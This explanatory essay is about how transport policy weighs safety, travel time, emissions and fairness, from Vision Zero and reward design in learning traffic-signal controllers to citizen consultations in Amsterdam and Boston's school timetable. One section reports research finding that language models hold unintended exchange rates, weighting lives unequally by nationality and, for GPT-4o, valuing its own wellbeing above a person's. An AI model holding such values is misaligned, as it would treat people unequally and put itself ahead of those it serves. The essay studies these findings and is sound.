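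Eindhoven's lists rank people's waiting time. Under a separate safety rule, signals should normally keep conflicting traffic apart. But the municipality lets engineers consider an exception when a junction would otherwise lack capacity, so drivers may sometimes turn across a crossing while pedestrians have green. In principle, Sweden's Vision Zero rejects such tradeoffs between safety and capacity.

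In October 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero by a large majority, with the aim that eventually nobody will die or suffer lasting injury in road traffic. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, state the ethical rule behind it: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality* reports that Claes Tingvall, who led road safety at the Swedish road agency, had begun to question the usual approach after a car hit a concrete foundation beside a road. A regional director told him that the agency would put up an identical one because the crash was the driver's fault, an attitude Tingvall said shocked him.

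The argument starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Road designers know this, and they know roughly what forces a human body can survive. If they build a road on which an ordinary mistake will kill someone, they share responsibility for the death, and saving other people travel time does not excuse it.

Speed then has to follow from safety. Tingvall and Haworth suggest these long-term maximum speeds, assuming well-designed cars and that everyone wears a seat belt:

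| Possible crash | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Two cars, side impact | 50 km/h |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h |
| Car and roadside only | 100 km/h or more |

A government that wants faster traffic has to build barriers, bridges or separate paths. The rule largely excludes minor injuries, so a junction with more crashes can count as safer if none of them causes lasting harm. Tingvall and Haworth also make an exception to the priority of safety for environmental problems that damage health, much as air quality law takes precedence over Eindhoven's lists.

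These speed limits also imply a tradeoff between travel time and deaths. Suppose a kilometre of city street carries 10,000 cars a day, each with 1.52 people. Driving it at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes 48 seconds longer, or about 74,000 person-hours a year in total. At the American rate of 628,000 hours per death, and ignoring injuries, the lower speed is worthwhile if it prevents one death every eight and a half years. On a street with 500 cars a day, preventing one death every 170 years would be enough. Vision Zero requires 30 km/h on both streets if cars can hit pedestrians there.

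Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, objected in 1999 that governments pursuing Vision Zero would still have to ration their resources. Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify a death should want to save as many lives as possible, whatever threatens them, but the last few road deaths may be extremely expensive to prevent. If $100 million would save two lives through new barriers or ten through better hospitals, a government that chooses the barriers saves eight fewer people. On this view, Vision Zero still trades the lives of patients for those of road users.

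One reply is that zero is a direction rather than a target for a particular date. Tingvall and Haworth would compare each road's speed with its design and use traffic volume to identify where changes matter most. This is a practical start, but Elvik's point still holds for now, because an agency that starts with the busiest roads leaves people on quieter ones at risk for longer.

Defenders can also point out that safety doesn't always need a large budget. A government that cannot afford barriers can lower the speed limit, so a lack of money never forces it to accept a dangerous road. This reply is better because Elvik's choice between barriers and hospitals leaves out this cheaper option. But a lower limit makes journeys longer. To call it right however much time travellers lose, one has to believe that no amount of time can outweigh even a tiny risk of death. Few people live that way, and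 slower roads can also lead to deaths if patients take longer to reach a hospital.

Another reply is that Vision Zero changes how designers work. An agency that asks only which improvements are worth their price may take the existing speeds and road layouts for granted, whereas the rule that no foreseeable mistake should be fatal makes designers look for a layout in which the conflict doesn't arise. This is a strong reason to use Vision Zero when designing a road, but it doesn't answer Elvik's objection about dividing a fixed budget. An agency can apply the speed table to every new junction and still use a price per death to decide which old junctions to rebuild first.

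## Weights in traffic controllers that learn

A signal engineer in Eindhoven can refuse to delay 800 drivers to save pedestrians one second. Researchers are now building controllers that learn by trial and error to change the lights in whatever way raises their reward. If the reward gives too little weight to pedestrians' waiting time, the controller will apply that weight every time it changes the lights.

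### From traffic to reward

These controllers use reinforcement learning. Every few seconds the controller receives a description of the traffic, chooses an action and gets a score called the reward. Over many simulated hours it learns which actions lead to a higher total reward.

Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, describe a typical design. The controller observes which lights are green and how many vehicles are moving or waiting on each of 12 routes through a junction. It then chooses one of eight combinations of green lights. Its reward is a weighted sum:

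reward = λ₁ × vehicles moving + λ₂ × vehicles waiting

The researchers set both weights, and the second must be negative for waiting to count as a loss. Since every vehicle is either moving or waiting, the two terms measure nearly the same thing, so the ratio between them matters less than it appears to. The formula's omissions matter more. It counts a bus with 40 passengers as one vehicle, and it gives pedestrians' waiting a weight of zero because pedestrians appear in neither the observations nor the reward.

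Most designs also discount later rewards, much as cost-benefit analysts discount later benefits. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per decision and a decision every five seconds, a reward five minutes away counts 55% as much as one now. A lower factor would give less weight to later queues caused by the controller's current decisions.

Researchers usually set some safety rules that the controller cannot change. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the controller can change only the length of each green light. The yellow light always lasts three seconds, and the order of the green lights stays the same.

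### Seven-tenths of what?

In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026), Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic of Trinity College Dublin trained one of their controllers on a weighted sum of the raw number of vehicles getting through a simulated junction and the raw carbon dioxide figure in grams per second. They tried nine weights and chose 0.7 for vehicles and 0.3 for emissions.

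In a five-second sample from the study, emissions counted about eight times as much as traffic flow, even though the weight on flow (0.7) was more than twice the weight on emissions (0.3). Four vehicles passed, which added 2.8 points (0.7 × 4). The traffic emitted 381.5 grams, or about 76 grams a second, which subtracted 22.9 points (0.3 × 76.3).

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one more vehicle counts as much as 2.3 grams of carbon dioxide a second, or about 12 grams over a five-second step. At the 2024 federal prices, 12 grams of carbon dioxide cost about as much as delaying one car by 0.3 seconds.

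If the researchers had recorded emissions in kilograms, the same weights would have equated one vehicle with 2.3 kilograms of emissions a second, and emissions would have had almost no influence. To keep the original tradeoff, they would have had to cut the weight on vehicles from 70% to 0.23%, which a search from 0.1 to 0.9 would have missed.

### Two sets of weights, two winners

Putting the measures on a common scale removes the units, but the choice of scale then affects the exchange rates, as in Virginia's formula. *EvoSignal* (2026), a study led from Monash University, shows how. A language model writes and repeatedly revises short programs for controlling signals, and a simulator tests each one. The search starts from 11 programs and makes 200 attempts at revision. It looks for the highest value of this score:

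score = Σ w / (1 + f/C)

Here f is a program's result on one measure, w is that measure's weight and C is its scale. The three measures are travel time (scale 100 seconds), the number of queued vehicles (100 vehicles) and waiting time (50 seconds). Waiting time is how long, on average, the currently stopped vehicles have been standing still.

The researchers ran the search with two sets of weights, using an hour of traffic at 12 junctions in the Chinese city of Jinan. Each search produced a different program:

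| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in its search (travel, queue, waiting) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
| Travel time | 277.7 s | 271.9 s |
| Queued vehicles | 163 | 156 |
| Waiting time | 34.3 s | 42.0 s |
| Score with A's weights | 0.398 | 0.388 |
| Score with B's weights | 0.333 | 0.339 |

Each program ranks higher under its own weights. Near program A's results, the first set of weights counts a second of waiting as much as 7.5 seconds of travel, even though it appears to put travel time first. Under the second set, a second of waiting counts as much as 0.8 seconds of travel. A large change in the scales can also reverse the ranking. With the first set of weights, program B would rank higher if the scale for waiting were 400 seconds instead of 50.

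The weights guide the search but don't guarantee the result. When the researchers tested both programs on a busier traffic pattern in Hangzhou, program A did better on all three measures, including the two that B's weights favoured.

Engineers can read the finished programs more easily than a neural network. But the weights don't appear in the code, which contains rules about queues, approaching vehicles and how long a road has gone without a green light. A city that changed its priorities would need to run a new search or edit those rules by hand.

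### Penalties for unequal queues and danger

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, put fairness and safety directly into the reward. They train robot cars to take turns with human drivers at junctions without signals. Each robot car chooses whether to stop or go, and its reward is:

reward = progress of its own queue − 0.2 × inequality − 0.5 × danger

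Inequality is the variance of queue lengths across eight approaches. The danger term applies when a car goes, and it rises with the number of vehicles about to cross the car's path. The car also loses a full point whenever a built-in safety system overrides its decision to go.

The weight on danger (0.5) is two and a half times the weight on inequality (0.2), but if queue lengths run from 0 to 1, the maximum danger penalty is ten times the maximum inequality penalty. The variance of queue lengths in that range can't exceed 0.25, so the inequality penalty can't exceed 0.05, while the danger penalty can reach 0.5. One full approach and seven empty ones would produce an inequality penalty of only about 0.02.

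Islam and Li tested the controller in a simulation of 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. When robot vehicles made up 90% of the traffic, the average wait on any approach stayed above a minute for at most 140 seconds, compared with 375 seconds under an earlier learned controller. Average waits were also a third shorter, so the new controller was both fairer and faster. The safety system overrode 2.9% of its decisions to go, down from 20.6%. When robot vehicles made up 40% of the traffic, the override rate fell only from 16.5% to 15.7%.

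These are large gains, but it is unclear how much comes from the weights. The new controller also received advance warning of vehicles on conflicting paths, and the comparison doesn't test the changes separately. Islam and Li chose the settings in preliminary experiments "to balance efficiency, fairness, and safety objectives", so the balance reflects their judgement.

### A reward said to need no weights

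Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, try to avoid choosing weights. Their reward is the average momentum (mass times speed) of the vehicles near a junction. They conclude that this reward balances efficiency, stability and emissions "without requiring manually weighted reward terms".

In the main test every vehicle has a mass of one, so the reward is average speed. This settles several tradeoffs. A driver who has been stopped for five minutes lowers the reward by the same amount each second as one who has just stopped. A full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver, and people on foot don't count.

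Compared with a controller rewarded for reducing waiting time, the momentum controller cut emissions from 16.2 to 14.3 kilograms and average travel time from 47.8 to 41.9 seconds, but it raised average waiting time from 4.4 to 16.7 seconds. The difference in emissions is only slightly larger than the variation between the waiting-time controller's three training runs.

For mixed traffic the researchers use real masses. This table shows the weights that result, assuming 40 people on a bus, the American average of 1.52 in a car, and one person on a motorcycle or in a truck:

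| Vehicle | Mass | Weight per vehicle (car = 1) | Weight per person (car occupant = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,500 kg | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 8,000 kg | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Bus | 12,000 kg | 8 | 0.30 |
| Motorcycle | 200 kg | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Under this weighting, a truck driver counts about 27 times as much as a bus passenger. The figure comes from a table of vehicle masses in a simulator, and a transport board would struggle to defend it in public.

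Using mass makes some sense because a heavy vehicle burns more fuel when it has to stop and speed up again. But the energy lost in braking rises with the square of speed, while momentum rises only in proportion to speed. Stopping from 50 km/h wastes four times as much energy as stopping from 25 km/h, but the reward penalizes it only twice as much. Momentum is therefore a rough measure of fuel use and a much worse measure of what people lose by waiting, and using it makes the tradeoff weights implicit rather than removing them.

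### A compromise that no weights select

Even well-chosen weights have a limitation. Suppose a junction can run one of three signal plans, each scored from 0 to 10 for drivers and for pedestrians. Plan A scores (10, 0), plan B scores (0, 10) and plan C scores (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Switching from C to A would be worse for pedestrians, and switching from C to B would be worse for drivers.

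If drivers have a weight of w and pedestrians have 1 − w, the scores are:

- A: 10w
- B: 10 × (1 − w)
- C: 4w + 4 × (1 − w) = 4

At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects C. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which a weighted sum can select only two of three decision rules.

Other formulas can select C. The Tchebycheff formula, which finds all three rules in that example, picks the rule whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is 10 for both groups and the weights are equal, A and B each have a largest shortfall of 10 and C has one of 6, so it selects C. A max-min formula, which picks the rule with the best score for the worst-served goal, also selects C. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a controller trained with max-min on simulated traffic lights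 did better for its worst-served goal than one trained on the average.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot capture everything an intelligent system should pursue, and that relying on one carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that a junction could alternate between A and B, which gives each group an average of 5 and beats C for both. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if a controller may choose between actions at random, linear weights can find every policy on the Pareto front. But if C scored (6, 6), it would beat alternating, and equal weights would select it.

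The weights don't determine how often the controller should alternate between plans A and B, so someone has to choose that separately. At w = 0.5, plan A, plan B and every mixture of them score 5, including a mixture that never serves pedestrians. At w = 0.51, the controller runs plan A all the time.

Whether alternating is acceptable depends on who gets the bad turns and how long they last. Every traffic signal alternates between roads within a minute or two, and few people mind. Alternating by day is very different, because someone who needs to cross the road on one of plan A's days gains nothing from plan B the next day. Alternating is also unacceptable where people need a minimum every time. If a score below 3 means that an ambulance gets through too late, the alternating plan fails one group or the other at every turn, while C never fails either.

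*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020) reports a case where mixing two policies in proportions of 65 to 35 gives better average results than a third policy. It adds that a more consistent policy may still be preferable for many problems. Mixing policies therefore works when only the average matters, but public agencies often have obligations to people that a good average doesn't meet.

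### Setting a limit and learning the price

Another approach is to set limits and let training find the penalty that enforces them. Satheesh and Powell limit how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a light or a combination of lights. The controller then maximises:

reward − λ × (violations − limit)

Here λ is the penalty for each violation, and training adjusts it. If the limit is 5% and the controller breaks the rule 12% of the time, λ rises, and the controller gives up more traffic flow to avoid violations. If violations fall to 3%, λ falls too. Once λ settles, it shows how much traffic flow the controller would give up to avoid one more violation. Officials can therefore choose a limit in units they understand and also see the tradeoff it implies.

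The researchers tested this on simulated traffic from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. Their controller earned 10% to 13% more reward on average than three others with fixed penalties. It still broke the limits, though usually less than the others did. Vehicle delay was only 2.7% lower than with the strongest of the others, and slightly higher when the researchers applied all three limits together.

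The limit also applies to an average over all lights at all junctions. In Hangzhou, with 16 junctions, a violation rate of 6% could mean that every junction occasionally breaks the rule or that one junction always does. Unlike an average, Eindhoven's maximum wait protects each person at each crossing. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* limits peaks as well as averages, which comes closer to a guarantee.

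A limit on unfairness also needs a definition of fairness. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) distinguishes fairness in how long vehicles wait from fairness in how many get through on each route. A controller could eventually let every driver on a quiet side street through and still make each of them wait far longer than drivers on the main road.

A limit that applies only on average is a poor substitute for a fixed safety rule. *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* treats unsafe situations caused by frequent switching as a constraint with a learned penalty. This is a reasonable way to discourage erratic signals, but simultaneous green lights for conflicting traffic should remain impossible whatever the penalty, as they are in conventional equipment.

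### Choosing from a menu

Researchers can also train many policies with different weights and let officials choose among the results. An official who does not know whether queues deserve a weight of 0.30 or 0.48 can still reasonably judge whether cutting travel time by 6 seconds, as *EvoSignal*'s program B did, is worth making stops 8 seconds longer.

The main drawback of training a separate controller for each set of weights is the computing time. Islam and Li needed 30 to 40 hours to train each version of their controller, so nine sets of weights would take 270 to 360 hours on the same machine. A single network that takes the weights as an input can avoid most of this training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses such a network for trucks, covering different balances of safety, time and energy.

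This gives officials the final choice, but researchers still decide which options to offer. If researchers don't measure pedestrians' waits, officials can't choose a policy to shorten them. If researchers generate the options with linear weights, plan C will be missing. The results listed for each option also describe only one traffic pattern. Officials who chose program B in Jinan for its shorter queues would have got longer queues on the busy Hangzhou roads.

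### One sentence instead of a weight

Zhao and colleagues used their weighted sum only as a comparison. In their main experiment, they replaced the weight with an instruction in English, telling a language model to "improve environmental impact while preserving or only marginally reducing throughput".

The process works in four steps:

1. The simulator records short stretches of traffic, and a template turns them into text, including how many vehicles passed and how much carbon dioxide they emitted.
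2. The language model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, reads two descriptions and says which better fits the instruction, or that it isn't sure.
3. A second model learns a reward that predicts these labels. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two scenes, the predicted chance of preferring the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a gap of one point means a 73% chance.
4. The controller learns to increase that reward.

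After training, the controller let through about as many vehicles as the weighted-sum version, but traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide a second instead of 60, or 8% more. It did better overall than controllers trained on traffic flow or emissions alone. Each run used about 20,000 labels, which cost 10 to 20 cents. The researchers note that their method avoided the search over nine weights.

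Using a language model still involved choosing an exchange rate. The researchers set its general direction when they wrote the sentence, and the language model's classifications of traffic losses as "marginal" or not determined the rest. The reward model then averaged those classifications into a rate that nobody stated. With the weighted sum, the researchers at least chose the number themselves, by watching simulated traffic and comparing several measures.

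The model also answered "not sure" for 44% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded those pairs. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it may have removed the most useful evidence about the tradeoff. If the model answers "not sure" when comparing a scene with one more vehicle to a scene with 10 fewer grams of emissions, that shows roughly how much weight it gives a vehicle relative to emissions.

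A second experiment shows how much the wording matters. With equal traffic in both directions, an instruction to balance them gave each about half of the flow. An instruction to "prioritise" north–south traffic because of buses raised that direction's share to 58%, and one to "ensure" high flow there because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%. The method responds to instructions, but a city official could not have predicted either percentage from the words.

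In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) use the language model more narrowly, to turn an operator's message about an emergency into a list of 16 zeros and ones marking which routes through the junction need priority. A separate controller then chooses the lights, using a reward that adds up five goals with weights the researchers set. If the language model fails, the list is all zeros and the controller continues without emergency priorities. An operator can check such a list quickly, which makes this safer than using a language model to weigh the whole tradeoff.

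### The exchange rates of language models

A language model that labels traffic scenes may bring its own values to the task. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such values by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility, a score for how much the model prefers an outcome, to each model's choices. For a number N of some good, such as lives saved in one country, they used a curve of this form:

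utility = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The team found that larger models made more consistent choices, and took this as evidence that models have real value systems. In questions about money now or later, GPT-4o's discount rate fell as the delay grew, as people's often does.

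In October 2025 a blogger using the name Arctotherium applied the method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. Most weighted lives unequally by race and sex, but the ratios differed greatly between models, and Grok 4 Fast weighted lives almost equally.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact ratios. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models express can change substantially with small changes in how a question is presented. The curve can also turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), and a is small when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. A gap of 0.23 between the two values of b gives a ratio of ten when a is 0.1, but only 1.26 when a is 1. A ratio of ten may therefore mean that nationality strongly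 affects the model's choices, or that they barely change between one life and ten.

This evidence shows that a model can have consistent leanings that nobody gave it on purpose, and that changing the model or the wording can alter them. It doesn't show how gpt-4.1-nano trades vehicles against grams of carbon dioxide, but a city that used a language model as a labeller could change that tradeoff just by installing an update.

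### What runs on real streets

All the signal controllers and robot cars in these experiments ran in simulators. The adaptive systems that many cities already use, such as SCOOT and SCATS, follow rules that engineers wrote, and they don't learn from a reward.

Some newer systems control or influence real signals. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first tested in Pittsburgh in 2012, continually plans which vehicles to let through next. Its developers have published its basic aim, to minimise the vehicles' total delay. Google's Green Light uses driving data to recommend new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. When Google announced in 2023 that the system was working at 70 junctions, it said the aims were fewer stops and lower emissions, but did not say how many seconds of delay it counted as equal to one stop. The British company VivaCity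 has tested reinforcement learning on public roads in Greater Manchester and says authorities can choose which road users to favour.

The experimental controllers are often easier to inspect. *EvoSignal*, Zhao and colleagues, and Satheesh and Powell have all published their code, but none of their controllers has yet run in real traffic.

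## Asking the public to set the weights

Officials, engineers and researchers chose most of the weights described so far. An agency can also ask the people affected to set the weights. Their answers depend heavily on how the agency asks, and it still has to decide how to combine those answers.

### The same person as driver and as citizen

Willingness to pay reflects what people choose for themselves. In 2017 a Dutch team found that people give safety more weight, relative to travel time, when they advise the government than when they choose their own route. To find out why, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee ran four experiments, reported in *The consumer-citizen duality*. Participants chose between faster and safer routes, both as drivers and as citizens, and then explained their choices.

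Some of the reasons concern how people see the risk. If a road carries 10 million trips a year and one person dies on it each year, a driver faces a risk of 1 in 10 million per trip, which hardly seems worth a one-minute detour to avoid. But if every driver refuses the detour, together they value preventing that death at less than 167,000 hours of travel time. A citizen who reads "one death a year" may well choose differently, although the facts are the same. Drivers also believed that their own risk was below average and that they could control it.

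Other reasons concern the role of government. Participants thought the government has a duty of care for the road network, while drivers are largely responsible for their own travel times. Some wanted the government to make every road safe so that they could take the fastest one without worrying. People who think this way don't contradict themselves when they want speed as drivers and safety as citizens.

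If drivers underestimate their risk, there is good reason to distrust the price their choices imply. The views about government are harder to judge, because they are moral opinions that an agency may or may not want to follow. People's private choices can also fail to reveal these views. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, give the example that Californians voted overwhelmingly to ban eggs from battery hens even though those were the most popular eggs in the state. A ban changes the whole market, which one shopper can do almost nothing to change by buying other eggs.

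### How Participatory Value Evaluation works

Participatory Value Evaluation is an online method that puts people in the position of the official who has to spend the money. It usually works like this:

1. The agency lists possible projects with their costs and predicted effects, and sets a budget too small to pay for all of them.
2. Each participant chooses a set of projects that fits the budget. Any money left over goes to next year. In some versions participants can also raise or lower taxes.
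3. Participants who don't want to choose can hand the decision to an expert.
4. Participants explain in writing why they chose each project.
5. Researchers fit a statistical model to the choices.

In simplified form, the model gives each project this value:

value = a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + a random term

Each x is a stated effect, such as deaths avoided per year, and each β is the weight that participants seem to put on it. The researchers show different participants different numbers for the same project. If more people choose a tunnel when it prevents more deaths, the β for deaths goes up. The constant a covers everything else that people like or dislike about the project. The model assumes that each person picks the most valuable set of projects the budget allows. *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2024) sets out the full version.

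As in any weighted sum, the ratio of two βs is the rate at which one term trades off against the other. The researchers also calculate the probability that a project is better for society than keeping the money for next year, counting every participant equally, whatever their income.

### Sixteen projects in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's regional transport authority commissioned a test of the method, which Mouter, Koster and colleagues (2018), in *Een Participatieve Waarde Evaluatie voor de Vervoerregio Amsterdam*, first reported. The 16 projects would have cost €386.5 million, and participants had €100 million to spend. Between June 2017 and March 2018, 2,498 people completed the exercise. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021), in *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis*, compared their choices with a standard Dutch cost-benefit analysis of the same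 projects. These nine show the main differences:

| Project | Cost | Net benefit in cost-benefit analysis | Rank in cost-benefit analysis | Rank from citizens' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway fly-over | €40m | €106.9m | 1 | 13 |
| Road extension to the Middenweg | €10m | €102.5m | 2 | 6 |
| Faster road link in Zaandam | €50m | €77.7m | 3 | 15 |
| Extra lane on Bovenkerkerweg | €10m | €75.3m | 4 | 12 |
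| Five traffic police officers | €20m | €69.9m | 5 | 4 |
| Car tunnel at the Vondelpark | €40m | €46.9m | 6 | 1 |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | €3m | €26.8m | 7 | 2 |
| Road safety lessons for children | €50m | €26.1m | 8 | 3 |
| New bus link to IJburg | €50m | −€26.0m | 16 | 16 |

The two methods differ mostly in where they rank car projects. Without the four car projects, both lists start with the same four safety projects, followed by a cycle and pedestrian bridge in Purmerend, and end with the same two projects. Cycling projects rank higher in the citizens' list largely because three of the car projects dropped below most of them.

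The disagreement still involves a lot of money. The best set of projects according to the citizens' choices is the two tunnels, the bridge and the safety lessons, which has a net benefit of €121 million at the prices in the cost-benefit analysis. The best set at those prices includes three car projects and has a net benefit of €419 million.

The difference comes from the weights given to deaths and travel time. The cost-benefit analysis valued an hour of travel time at €9 and preventing a death at €2.6 million, which makes one death equivalent to about 289,000 hours. In the citizens' choices, preventing one death a year counted as much as saving 3.3 million minutes every working day, or some 13 million hours a year, about 45 times as many. This ratio is very uncertain because the estimated weight on minutes was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

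The citizens' verdicts on individual projects were not very firm either. The probability that a project was worthwhile ranged only from 31% for the bus link to 56% for the Vondelpark tunnel. Participants disagreed, and many spent €90 million on the tunnel and the safety lessons, which left little evidence of what they thought of the other projects.

Part of the gap has also closed since. The official Dutch price of a death is now close to €6.3 million, according to *Breid kosten-batenanalyse uit met analyse collectieve betalingsbereidheid* (Mouter and de Vries, 2026). With the other prices unchanged, this price would raise the net benefit of the Vondelpark tunnel from €47 million to €76 million and move it ahead of the extra lane, though the fly-over would still be well ahead of both.

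### When people ignore the numbers

The weakest point of the Amsterdam results is that the size of a time saving made no clear difference to people's choices. Participants may have liked the idea of a quicker journey without caring much whether it was two minutes quicker or four. If so, their choices don't provide a reliable weight for each minute saved, and the constants explain most of what they chose. A ranking of these 16 projects can still be valid, but an agency can't safely use the weights to assess another project.

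Some participants also disregarded what the researchers told them. The authority's staff expected a fast cycle route along the Amstelveenseweg to have no effect on safety, and the exercise presented it that way, but 23% of the reasons people gave for choosing it were about safety. In addition, 281 people chose the extra police officers because they thought traffic laws should be enforced for their own sake.

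Mouter and colleagues reply that participants may know things officials don't. In Ilpendam, participants wrote that pedestrians run across a busy road on red to catch their bus, which officials had not known. This is useful evidence, and analysts should check it by observing the crossing. If participants are right about the danger, analysts should correct the predicted number of injuries. Counting the danger only through participants' general support for the project would confuse the project's effects with how much those effects matter.

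The wording of the options can also change the result. In a 2024 consultation for the Dutch transport ministry, participants said which of 14 goals should get more attention. The two goals that contained the word "important", as in access to "important facilities", both finished in the top four. Mouter, Mulder and de Vries (2025), in *How do citizens prioritize the accessibility goals of the Dutch national government*, acknowledge that the word may have helped those goals. They had discussed the design with 25 outside stakeholders, who could notice a missing goal but had no way to measure the effect of a word. Showing half the participants a version without "important" would measure that effect.

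The results can also depend on who answers. Nouws, a student at Delft University of Technology, lists self-selection among the method's problems, alongside framing and misinterpretation. The ministry's consultation shows how large the problem can be. It used both a recruited panel of 3,020 people and an open website that drew 3,763. Highly educated people made up 38% of the panel and 86% of the website's users. The panel wanted the government to do more to keep freight cheap, while the website's users wanted it to do less. The ministry relied mainly on the panel, and used the website to let everyone have a say and to see which groups might mobilise for or against a policy.

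A panel can still be unrepresentative. In the Amsterdam study, only 26% of the people recruited finished, and older people, men and people with high incomes were overrepresented. Researchers can reweight answers by age or district, but they can't correct for interest in transport if they didn't measure it.

People also favoured projects near home. In the Purmerend area, 28% of participants chose only local projects, but in the south-east of Amsterdam, 37% chose none in their own area. When the researchers reweighted the sample by district, the top two sets of projects swapped places and little else changed. In an earlier exercise on flood protection along the river Waal, people living near the river made much the same choices as people in the rest of the country. Local favouritism therefore seems a fairly weak reason to reject the method, though it is a reason to recruit participants in proportion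 to population.

### What the Dutch government does with the answers

The 2024 consultation influenced national policy. The ministry was deciding whether to guarantee everyone a basic level of access, increase total access as much as possible, or reduce differences between areas. Participants gave high priority to reaching schools and hospitals, affordable travel and access for disabled people, and low priority to shorter travel times. The government chose the guarantee in its 2025 policy statement, "accessibility up to standard". The officials involved told Mouter and colleagues that the results helped them choose, because otherwise everything in such discussions counts as important.

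The consultation didn't produce a tradeoff weight, though. Participants moved sliders between less and more attention, but nobody said how many minutes of other people's travel time they would trade for a reachable hospital.

For Amsterdam's transport authority, Mouter and de Vries did estimate such prices. They asked 2,084 people to choose between pairs of policies that differed in their effects and in a one-off tax on every household. Dividing the weight on an effect by the weight on a euro of tax gives the amount an average household would pay, and multiplying by the region's 838,000 households gives a price:

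| Effect | Price |
|---|---|
| One road death fewer per year | €6,356,000 |
| One serious injury fewer per year | €406,000 |
| One more resident who can reach key facilities within 15 minutes | €14,475 |
| One more resident who dares to cycle alone | €13,878 |
| One more resident who can use public transport and so take part fully | €1,516 |

The price of a death is almost the same as the official one, so asking people as citizens doesn't always give a higher price for safety in euros, even if it gives safety more weight relative to time. The prices for cycling with confidence and for usable public transport are new, and Mouter and de Vries want analysts to add them to cost-benefit analysis. They expect the objection that this would mix private and public valuations, and reply that the Dutch carbon price already comes from climate scenarios rather than from what consumers would pay.

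A mistake in the paper's worked example shows how much one weight can change a result. The example scores an imaginary Project Y at −0.02, a small net loss, using a weight of 0.002 for access to key facilities. In the paper's results, that weight belongs to access to work, and the weight for facilities is 0.009. With the correct weight, the score becomes about +0.13, which makes the project worth building.

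Mouter and de Vries both work for Populytics, a company that runs such studies, and Mouter has co-written most of the research on the method. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *PWE en het MIRT-proces* (2024), an outside evaluation by the consultancies Ecorys and Movares, concluded that the method can supplement cost-benefit analysis but not replace it. It recommended giving the data from one consultation to a second team to see whether they get the same results, and then splitting a group of citizens between two research organisations. The method needs to pass both tests before its prices go into a national table.

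The method also works less well when the parties are already in conflict. Residents' groups, the airport and environmental organisations couldn't agree on the design of a consultation on the future of Schiphol Airport, which had 2,466 participants. The researchers made the questionnaire very long to satisfy them all, and *Beyond face Validity* (de Ruijter, Tuit and Mouter, 2025) found that participants were relatively dissatisfied with how valid it seemed. People in other consultations have objected to choosing from options that experts picked in advance.

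### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools surveyed families and staff about start times and held public meetings, then left the balancing of preferences to an optimiser. Most schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several of them each morning. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the optimiser, which searched for a better timetable while estimating the cost of the buses it would need.

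In December 2017 the city's School Committee unanimously approved the aims. Secondary pupils should start after 8:00 where possible, because early starts cut into teenagers' sleep, and primary pupils should finish before 4:00. The timetable should also suit pupils with complex medical needs and cut bus costs so that schools could spend more on teaching.

The program did very well by those standards. The share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%. But buses still had to make several runs, so many primary schools would have moved to 7:15, some from 9:30. More than four in five schools would have had a new start time.

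Parents of young children objected to the early mornings and to needing childcare in the early afternoon. Civil rights groups warned that the changes would be hardest on low-income parents who can't choose their working hours. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable on 22 December, about two weeks after publishing it.

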